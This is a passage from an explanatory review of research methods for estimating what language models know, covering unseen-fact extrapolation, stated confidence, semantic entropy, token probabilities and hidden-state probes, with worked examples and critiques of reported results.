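For another 12 answers, t is 1 and the estimate is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 new theorems. For another 120 answers, t is 10 and the estimate is 50 − 200 + 1,000 = 850, which is more theorems than 120 answers can contain. Beyond t = 1, the powers of t grow so quickly that the formula becomes useless.

KnowSum uses a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms. It multiplies the term for theorems named s times by the probability of at least s successes in k trials, where each trial succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1). When t is 10, the estimate for the small example is about 15 if k is 6 and about 40 if k is 10. Real samples are much larger. Li and colleagues chose k by testing how well each value predicted held-out answers.

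Accounting for unseen theorems changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). In a similar experiment, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters named 1,777 human diseases, with an estimated total of 7,564. The reference list contains 11,872 diseases, so the model named 15% of them and would eventually name 64% if the estimate is right.

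Estimates of this kind are open to doubt because the standard theory assumes that answers are independent draws from an unchanging source, while a model listing 20 theorems tends to avoid repeating itself. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) shows that dependence between species adds a separate term to the error of the basic estimate.

Li and colleagues also published totals extrapolated to 100 times the size of their sample. The method predicted held-back answers well, but only up to three times the sample size. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the source, reliable prediction is possible only up to a multiple roughly proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 13 for 600,000 answers. Li and colleagues chose 100 because their estimates had nearly stopped growing at around 80. But the smoothed formula levels off whatever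 the data. With k at 6, the estimate for the small example levels off at 20, however many more theorems the model could name.

Some of the published totals contradict each other. For Mistral-7B, the estimate is 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body, but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. Other totals are hard to believe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's leading models in early 2025, is estimated to know 201 theorems, and a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters 1,331. Claude probably kept naming the same famous theorems. Clearer instructions and longer lists increased the estimates in Li and colleagues' own tests. The totals are therefore better understood as a guess at how much one prompt would eventually draw out of a model than as a count of what it knows. Li and colleagues also point out that a model can name a theorem without understanding it.

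### Facts that never come up

Open-ended questioning turns up material that a test writer would be unlikely to include. GPTKB, for example, contains 24,000 triples about people's hobbies, which Wikidata has no standard way to record. Open-ended questioning also reveals false assertions that nobody would have thought to ask about, like the one about McKinley's district. Researchers still need outside sources to recognise these as false, because a hidden-state probe may not flag a falsehood that the model strongly represents as true.

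A large collection also exposes inconsistencies. Of 318,000 triples in GPTKB that name someone's spouse, only 8,000 have a matching triple in the other direction.

A missing triple does not show that the model lacks the fact. Some LLMpedia articles lead to no others only because the run ended before their links were processed. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouse statements. It answered 9% correctly, gave no answer for 13%, and got the rest wrong. The model therefore failed to produce most of these facts even when asked, but reverse questions like these are unusually hard, so other kinds of missing fact may be easier to recover.

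The collection also can't show what share of a field it covers, even if every statement in it is true. If a model questioned about contract law never mentions a particular Privy Council decision, only someone with a separate list of cases would notice the omission.

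## Can a probe tell whether a model knows an answer before it gives one?

An answer key can show whether a model knows a fact, but people with real questions seldom have one, so they need evidence from the model itself. Researchers have studied four kinds: the confidence a model states, the agreement among several of its answers, the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and its hidden states. The first two require only the model's text. A company may not release token probabilities, and reading hidden states requires a copy of the model.

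### Asking the model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, began this line of research at Anthropic, using models with up to 52 billion parameters. In their first method, *P(True)*, the model answers a question and then gets its own answer back with the options "True" and "False". The score is the probability the model assigns to "True". Without solved examples in the prompt, the score was usually close to 50% and not very informative. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated.

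Their second method, *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know", needs no proposed answer. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were correct, for example, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the label from the question alone.

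On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUC of 0.864. The same model scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing a passage from a story. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data raised the LAMBADA score to 0.853, so most of the shortfall came from training only on trivia.

P(IK) measures whether the model will answer correctly, which isn't quite the same as parametric knowledge. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. A model can also answer correctly by luck. If asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picked whole numbers at random from that range would be right about three-quarters of the time.

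Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but dropped the idea when early experiments showed no major gains. Later researchers returned to stated confidence, often just by asking the model for it, because anyone can do that with any model. The results have been mixed at best. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

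Larger models can be badly calibrated too. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unknowable. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if the model stated 90% and about 0.06 if it stated 25%. Several models had reasonable accuracy but scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

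*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence, though combining a model's stated confidence with repeated sampling can help. *Position* (2026) adds that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs.

A model's stated confidence still gives some information about whether its answer is correct. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.702. But when Kim and Kang supplied the answers, the models gave a plausible wrong answer nearly as much confidence as the correct one, so stated confidence may partly reflect how plausible an answer looks.

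### Comparing several answers

The second signal is how consistently a model answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Its answers tend to vary more when it is guessing than when it has learned the fact. Consistency can be measured by comparing the answers with one another, without the answer key needed to label facts as known, weak or unknown.

The comparison must ignore wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers and use another model to group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, if pₖ is the share of answers in group k, then

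semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Toledo District and answers Punta Gorda seven times and Belmopan three times. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. A low value suggests that the model knows the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUC for predicting errors was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning and 0.698 for P(True). A version that uses only the text of the answers did about as well as one that also uses token probabilities.

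The grouping sometimes goes wrong. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

Consistent errors are a more serious problem. If a model answers on all ten tries that there is a seahorse emoji, its answers have a semantic entropy of 0, the same as if it had correctly named the capital of France every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

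### Reading token probabilities

Kim and Kang score a whole answer by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives its tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just for having more tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the score is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.65. Calculating the score takes almost no compute beyond what the model uses to generate the answer.

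The token-probability score depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer the same and changed only that text. When the answers followed the bare question, the average score was 0.149 and the AUC was 0.568, compared with 0.732 and 0.757 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.702, so it beat token probability only in the bare-question setup. This may help explain why earlier comparisons of the two signals disagreed.

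Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. After a bare question, a model is probably more likely to write a full sentence than a name on its own, so it gives the name alone a low probability even if it knows it. Someone using token probabilities should therefore score an answer with the same prompt that produced it.

The choice between stated confidence and token probability may also matter more in some languages than in others. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two on an African-language version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. It measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The error was 56 percentage points for stated confidence and 43 for token probability. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated.

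Combining a model's certainty with the consistency of its reasoning can reduce calibration error. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), this method had a calibration error of 12.9 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of scientific claims, compared with 23.5 for the model's stated confidence.

### How to build a hidden-state probe

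Agreement and answer probabilities are available only after the model has written something. A hidden-state probe can make its prediction as soon as the model has read the question. The recipe that Aijaz and colleagues used on their Arabic Wikipedia facts is typical:

1. *Label some questions.* The researchers chose 5,000 that the model had already answered eight times each, half of them known and half unknown. Each half contained equal numbers of Arabic and English questions, so the probe could not succeed by recognising the language.
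2. *Run each question through the model once.* The model reads the prompt and stops before generating its first token.
3. *Save the hidden state of the last prompt token.* A token's hidden state can only reflect that token and the ones before it, so the last token is the one that can reflect the whole question. The state is several thousand numbers long, and middle layers usually work best.
4. *Fit a linear classifier.* It gives every position in the list a weight, chosen so that known questions score close to 1 and unknown ones close to 0.
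5. *Test it on other questions.* The researchers divided the questions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had served as the test.
6. *Choose a cut-off.* The system answers questions that score above it and abstains on the rest. The best cut-off depends on how costly a wrong answer is.

If the hidden state is the list h₁, h₂, …, h_d, the score is

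score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. Aijaz and colleagues used *ridge regression*, which finds the values that minimise

sum over questions of (label − score)² + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

where the label is, for example, 1 for a known fact and 0 for an unknown one. The second term discourages large weights. Without it, a classifier with thousands of weights and only 4,000 training questions could fit accidents of the training set. The number λ sets how strong the penalty is.

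As a toy case, suppose that a hidden state has only three numbers, and that training has produced weights of 0.5, −0.25 and 1 with a constant of 0.1. The probe then scores four test questions:

| Question | Hidden state | Calculation | Score | Actual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 | 0.70 | known |
| B | (0.2, 0.6, 0.35) | 0.1 − 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.1 | 0.40 | known |
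| C | (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 − 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.45 | unknown |
| D | (0.2, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.10 | unknown |

There are four ways to pair a known question with an unknown one. The known question scores higher in all of them except B with C, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would answer only A and miss B, which the model also knows. With a cut-off of 0.3, it would answer A, B and C, and probably get C wrong. The AUC is the same at both cut-offs because it depends only on the order of the scores.

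### Scoring an entity

Before researchers built this kind of probe for single facts on a large scale, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built one for entities such as Napoleon or the Empire State Building. Their probe, KEEN, predicts what share of common questions about an entity a model will answer correctly. The model reads only the words "This document describes" and the entity's name. The researchers take the hidden state of the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model. After rescaling the numbers and averaging across the layers, they compute

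score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d))

where z is the averaged state. This formula keeps every score between 0 and 1, as a share must be.

The study used 3,472 entities, with an average of 5.3 questions each. For six models, the probe's score on entities left out of its training had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's accuracy, compared with at most 0.32 for the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. The probe therefore accounts for 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation), and page views for no more than about 10%.

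Gottesman and Geva then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further on passages about particular entities. On average, its accuracy on those entities rose by 0.16 and their KEEN scores by 0.18. Its accuracy on other entities fell, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. They examined 85 entities with this pattern, for which average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24. When they took hidden states from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the network, skipping the layers in between, the model regained nearly all the lost accuracy. It still encoded the facts but had stopped recalling them. A high KEEN score can therefore mean that the model holds information about an entity even though its answers will be wrong.

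KEEN also gives the same score to every question about an entity. It might predict that a model will get 55% of questions about Napoleon right, but it cannot predict whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended.

### Results by layer and model size

Aijaz and colleagues' probe makes a separate prediction for each question. They trained one at every layer of three models:

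| Model | Best layer | Depth | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 50% | 0.953 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 33 of 48 | 69% | 0.923 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 of 60 | 65% | 0.890 |

In all three models, the AUC levelled off at about the middle layer, so the choice among later layers matters little. Reporting the best layer makes the figures slightly too high, though probably by less than 0.01 with 5,000 questions.

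The researchers checked whether the probe relied on something simpler than knowledge. A classifier given only the question's length had an AUC of at most 0.58, and one given only the article's popularity had at most 0.60. When they shuffled the labels, the probe's AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level. For Gemma-4-31B, matching known and unknown questions by length lowered the AUC from 0.890 to 0.831, so length does not explain most of the result, but it may explain some.

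One of their controls, a probe trained at layer 0, before the model has done any processing, cannot show whether the wording of the questions gives the labels away. It also had an AUC of about 0.5, but it would have scored that either way. The probe reads the hidden state of the marker that opens the model's turn. Every prompt ends with this marker, and at layer 0 its hidden state is the same for every question. These controls therefore do not show whether the probe detects knowledge or some other feature of questions that models tend to get right.

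Aijaz and colleagues also left the hardest cases out of the test. They excluded weak facts and unknown facts that the model had answered correctly once, so the only unknown facts left were those it got wrong all eight times. The results don't show how the probe would score a fact that the model gets right half the time.

A high AUC could easily hide a probe's inability to distinguish the omitted weak facts from known ones. In Arabic, 4.0% of the whole collection was weak for Gemma-4-31B, or nearly one weak fact for every three known ones. If the probe could not distinguish the two at all, weak facts would make up about 24% of all the known and weak facts that it passed. Yet if researchers counted weak facts as ones the model doesn't know, the AUC would fall only from 0.89 to about 0.87, because weak facts would be less than 5% of that group.

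The AUC was lower for the larger models. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that a larger model's knowledge may be harder to detect with a linear classifier. With only three models from two families, the trend could also be a coincidence, or a result of which facts each model knows. Llama-3.1-8B knows very few of these facts, and those are probably unusually prominent and easy to tell apart from the rest. A larger model also knows some obscure facts, which look more like the ones it doesn't know. Testing all three models only on facts that they all know or all don't know would help separate these explanations.

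Aijaz and colleagues did not build probes for gpt-oss-120B or Qwen3.6-35B. Both are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Sampling answers from these two models takes the most computing, so a probe would save the most there.

### Doing without an answer key

Correctness labels are expensive to collect, and labels from one field may not suit another. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid them by training a probe to predict whether a model's answers agree in meaning. They sample ten answers to each training question, compute the semantic entropy (how much the answers vary in meaning), and label it high or low. A linear probe learns to predict this label from a hidden state, either at the last token of the question or near the end of an answer. The trained probe needs no repeated sampling.

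These probes worked better on new question sets than probes trained on correctness, although drawing ten answers was still more accurate. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's own uncertainty is easier to find in its hidden states than the truth of its answer, which depends on facts outside the model. The probes share a weakness with semantic entropy, because they are trained to treat a falsehood that the model always repeats like a fact that it knows.

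Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, use no training data at all. They ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately, and tell it to reply only "Yes" or "No". Before it replies, they compare the raw scores that it gives to the two words:

P(Yes) = e^(score of Yes) / (e^(score of Yes) + e^(score of No))

*Internal Confidence* is a weighted average of this calculation's results at every layer and for several of the last tokens in the prompt. Each calculation uses the part of the model that normally turns the final hidden state into word scores. The average favours the last layer and the last token, and the weights shrink quickly with distance from them. The weight one layer before the last is about 37% of the last layer's, and the weight two layers before is about 2%.

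In Chen and colleagues' test, the average AUC over two sets of factual questions and one set of mathematics problems was 0.60 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.64 for one with 8 billion and 0.67 for one with 14 billion. On TriviaQA alone, the largest model reached 0.72. These scores are far below those of Aijaz and colleagues' trained probe, but the test was also harder, because Chen and colleagues labelled each question by a single answer and kept the borderline cases.

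The main benefit of Internal Confidence is speed. On the mathematics problems, it took 0.3 seconds per question with the 14-billion-parameter model, while semantic entropy took 151.8 seconds. Chen and colleagues describe its AUC of 0.668 on this test as the best of the methods they compared, but their own results include a higher AUC, 0.685, for the probability of the whole answer, which took 25.1 seconds. They acknowledge elsewhere that Internal Confidence still performs worse than methods that examine an answer.

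Internal Confidence relies mostly on the last layers, whereas trained probes work best nearer the middle. These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues interpret every layer with a part of the model designed for the last one, while a trained probe learns separate weights for each layer.

### Probes in other languages

Labelled questions are scarce in many languages, so it would be useful to train a probe in one language and apply it in another. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, using models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Aijaz and colleagues trained on Arabic and English together, so their work did not test transfer between languages.

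One of their datasets pairs questions that rest on a false premise with corrected versions. For example, it pairs a question about when Google released ChatGPT with one about when OpenAI did. They translated the questions into seven other languages and trained a separate probe for each language at each layer. Probes transferred between languages worst in the early layers and best in the middle or slightly later layers. Even at the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English but only 79% in Khmer.

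Xiao and colleagues found that much of this gap comes from a regular difference between hidden states in the two languages. Adding the average difference to each state improved transfer considerably. Using a fitted matrix to convert states from one language to the other nearly closed the gap. Fitting the matrix requires the same questions in both languages, but no labels for which ones are answerable.

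A probe trained on Khmer worked better on converted states from other languages than on Khmer itself. The researchers suggest that the conversion removes details specific to those languages that would otherwise interfere with the probe.

These results show that a probe for one kind of unanswerable question can transfer to another language, but they don't show the same for a probe that separates known from unknown facts. Xiao and colleagues' other datasets contain questions about invented entities and statements that are true or false. None of the three datasets labels real facts by whether the model being tested can recall them. A probe might easily detect the false premise in a question that assumes Google released ChatGPT, yet fail to detect that the model can't recall a singer's birthplace.

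### Cost, accuracy and access

The table compares the main signals. The AUCs come from different models, questions and definitions of knowing, so they cannot rank the methods.

| Signal | Access needed | Answers written before the score | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, in Kim and Kang | text | one, with its confidence | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy, in Farquhar and colleagues | text | ten | 0.79 |
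| Token probability, in Kim and Kang | token probabilities | one | 0.57 to 0.76, depending on the prompt |
| P(IK), in Kadavath and colleagues | the model's parameters, and labelled questions | none | 0.86 on trivia, 0.61 on LAMBADA |
| Internal Confidence, in Chen and colleagues | hidden states | none | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| Linear probe, in Aijaz and colleagues | hidden states, and labelled questions | none | 0.89 to 0.95, without borderline facts |

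The linear probe has the highest figures in the table, but sampling did better when researchers compared methods on the same questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state had an average AUC of 0.687, about 0.1 below semantic entropy. A probe on a middle layer might have done better, but Kossen and colleagues also found sampling more accurate than their probes.

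A probe may add little once several answers are available to compare. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on the early reasoning of a small model solving logic puzzles. The probe predicted success fairly well, but using it alongside agreement among the finished answers was not measurably better for deciding when to abstain than using agreement alone. Whether this holds for factual questions is unknown.

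The main advantage of a probe is therefore that it uses little compute. The model has to process the question anyway, and computing the score takes a tiny fraction of the work of generating an answer. Running about 1.6 million questions through Gemma-4-12B to collect hidden states would take less than an hour on an eight-chip machine, while sampling eight answers to each would take 39 hours.

Getting the labels takes extra work. Gemma-4-12B knew so few of the facts that finding 1,250 known ones in each language takes roughly 19,000 Arabic questions and 12,500 English ones. The work is worthwhile for a company that handles millions of questions in one field, but not for someone with a few dozen. For a small number of important questions, comparing ten answers to each one is better.

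Users of a closed model, which is available only through its owner's service, can always ask for its confidence and compare repeated answers. They can also approximate P(Yes) by asking many times whether the model can answer the question and calculating the share of yes replies. They can get token probabilities only if the company releases them, and its policy can change. OpenAI did not release token probabilities for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time their paper was published.

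Outsiders normally can't access a closed model's hidden states, so only its owner can build a probe on it or calculate its Internal Confidence. An outsider could instead build a probe on an open model, since different models lack many of the same facts. However, Aijaz and colleagues tested that overlap only among open models. A leading closed model probably knows many facts that a small open one does not, so relying on the small model's probe would often mean abstaining when the closed model could have answered correctly.

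## Do probes detect knowledge or something that accompanies it?

A hidden-state probe can predict fairly well whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. The probe may be detecting the stored fact, how hard the question looks, or how confident the model is, which token probabilities already reveal. Some researchers make the stronger claim that hidden states contain correct answers the model fails to give. Testing either idea requires comparing the probe with the best prediction possible without looking inside the model.

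### Evidence for hidden knowledge

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained probes on the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, the probe for one Mistral model separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output. For a Llama model the gap was smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

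They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on all three sets of questions. It helped little where the model already usually answered correctly. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions on which the model showed no preference for the correct answer.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the claim into a definition. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers and give every answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, under that way of scoring, is

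K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* score can use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, although B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly. P(True), in which the model judges a proposed answer, ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight.

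The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each and added the answer from the key if the model had not produced it. No person or thing in the probe's training questions appeared in its test questions, so the probe could not learn the tested facts during its own training. The probe gave a higher K than any of the three external scores for every model and type of question. The average gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or about 40% overall. In a smaller test, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%.

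These gaps are relative, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as a 40% gap but does not mean that 40% of the model's knowledge is hidden. In practice, using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Chance may explain part of this. The Volvo example had only four wrong candidates, so a random ordering would put a single correct answer first a fifth of the time. Many questions probably have more wrong candidates, and chance would explain less of the result on those.

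*Revealing economic facts* (2025) offers further support by showing that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. This held for language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. However, hidden states probably represent many things about a place, such as its size and how urban it is. A linear model could estimate an unemployment rate from those even if the language model had not stored the rate.

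### A model that always answers yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of the supposedly hidden information is already in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The rest differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, such as an added "not".

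The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964 on argument structures that were absent from the probe's training data. The model's activations therefore seem to contain a lot of information that is missing from its answers.

Before it answers, however, the model gives a raw score to each possible word. Villuri and colleagues calculated

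margin = score of YES − score of NO

This margin had an AUC of 0.887 with no probe or training. The model gives the higher-scoring answer, so it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, which it always was here. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model will answer YES to all four, but a cut-off of 3.5 would separate the valid from the invalid.

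Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new cut-off on 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, moving the average margin close to zero and raising accuracy to 81.4%.

The margin accounts for about 83% of the probe's advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5). The remaining gap in AUC was 0.076 for this model, but only 0.010 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.008 for one with 8 billion. However, on the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model judged wrongly, a probe still gave the right verdict 63.4% of the time.

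The experiment tests logical verification. The premises are in the prompt, so the model does not have to recall stored facts. Part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe given only the conclusions still had an AUC of 0.817.

To remove that clue, Villuri and colleagues built a second task, in which the model had to verify where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On short routes, the probe had an AUC of 0.704 and the margin had an AUC of 0.587, so the margin's advantage over chance was less than half the probe's. On longer routes, neither did much better than chance. In their experiments, then, a misplaced cut-off explains most of the gap in one task but much less of it in another.

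### Does a misplaced cut-off explain the 40% gap?

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result. K depends only on the order of the scores for a single question, so adding the same amount to every score leaves K unchanged. Their probe also beat P(True), which plays much the same role as the margin and was the best external score in every setting. The objection applies better to studies that compare a probe with the answers a model actually gives, as Orgad and colleagues did when they used a probe to choose among 30 answers.

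The 40% figure could still be too high. The definition requires hidden knowledge to exceed what any external score can reveal, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three, none of which was trained on the labelled examples used to train the probe. A classifier trained on those examples to combine all three scores would be a fairer comparison. Gekhman and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound because a better probe might find more hidden knowledge, but a better external score would shrink the gap.

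Output scores are also easy to miscalculate. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined the default P(True) score in the software library lm-polygraph, which reads the probability of "True" at a point where the model tends to write something else, such as the letter of an answer. For Qwen3-4B, the resulting AUC was 0.423 on MMLU and 0.185 on TriviaQA, both worse than guessing. Almost any probe would look good compared with these scores. Gekhman and colleagues probably did not have this problem, since P(True) was their strongest external score.

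Other evidence suggests that output confidence explains much, but not all, of what probes detect. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training.

The size of any gain also depends on which output score the hidden states are compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions with known answers to calculate the average difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers. They then scored new answers by how far the answers' hidden states lay in that direction. Across five models, this method beat the models' own probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on two knowledge tests, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. On TruthfulQA,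 whose wrong answers are often popular misconceptions, the gain was 38 to 52 points.

The only output baseline was the probability of each option's text after the question, adjusted for length. With this baseline, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters chose the right option on only 48% of ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 80% for the direction. The baseline is weak because it scores each option without showing the model the others, and a common phrase can score highest just because its wording is common. A stronger baseline might remove much of the gain.

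The gain on TruthfulQA may have another explanation. Armstrong and colleagues interpret the TruthfulQA direction as separating overconfident answers from calibrated ones. A direction could do well on that test by favouring cautious wording, whether or not the model knows the fact in question.

The studies suggest that, for some models and questions, hidden states contain information that a good output score misses. The studies do not support a general figure of 40%.

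### Clues in the question and the answer

A probe may also succeed by picking up clues that are visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues found this when they had models write conclusions instead of judging them. They compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, including its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking, and the probe had 0.818. Many wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot without access to the model.

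The way answers were marked also affected the results. When labels came from counting shared keywords, the features and the probe predicted them about equally well, with AUCs of 0.870 and 0.856. But keyword counts partly reflect an answer's length and form, so a probe can predict these labels without detecting whether the answer is right. When two stronger models marked the answers more carefully, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

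Answers to factual questions are often a name or a date, so their form is a weaker clue to whether they are correct. The question may be a stronger clue, because some kinds of question are much harder than others. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), accuracy was 62%, 33% and 20% in three categories of question. The best baseline using only features of the prompt predicted correctness nearly as well as the hidden states did. Predictions from the hidden states were 2.4 percentage points more accurate over all questions and 2.5 points less accurate among the obscure ones, and both differences were within the noise.

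*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states add to a baseline that combines several output signals. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a fixed database, it raised the AUC by no more than 0.004. In that task, the identifier's identity alone gave an AUC of 0.983 for Qwen, so a probe could score very well by recognising the identifier.

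### Transfer between tasks

A probe that detects a general signal of truth should also work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but their AUC was little higher than that of a simple score based on token probabilities. The part of the signal that transfers therefore seems to be mostly the model's confidence, which can already be measured from its output.

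Even the scores above chance are somewhat inflated, because Orgad and colleagues also counted a probe as successful if it ranked answers in reverse. An AUC of 0.3 on a new dataset therefore became 0.7. Someone using the probe in a new field without labels would not know to reverse its ranking.

Transfer was better between similar tasks, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles, which both depend on recalling facts. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern. A direction learned from science questions also helped with world history, although they compared it with the same weak baseline. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the natural continuation of a passage, the direction scored 11 to 27 points below the baseline.

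A change of format can matter as much as a change of subject. When Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose among five freely written answers to each TriviaQA question, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. They attribute the failure to these answers being longer and ending in different kinds of words from the short answers used to find the direction. A law firm that wants a probe for contract law should therefore test it on contract law, with answers in the form its lawyers will see.

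### When methods disagree

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of deciding whether a model knows an answer. One was a classifier trained on hidden states. The others used token probability, stated confidence, asking the model to review its answer, asking whether it needed more information, and adding a "none of the above" option. On HellaSwag, some pairs of methods gave the same verdict about a Mistral model on only 7% of the questions.

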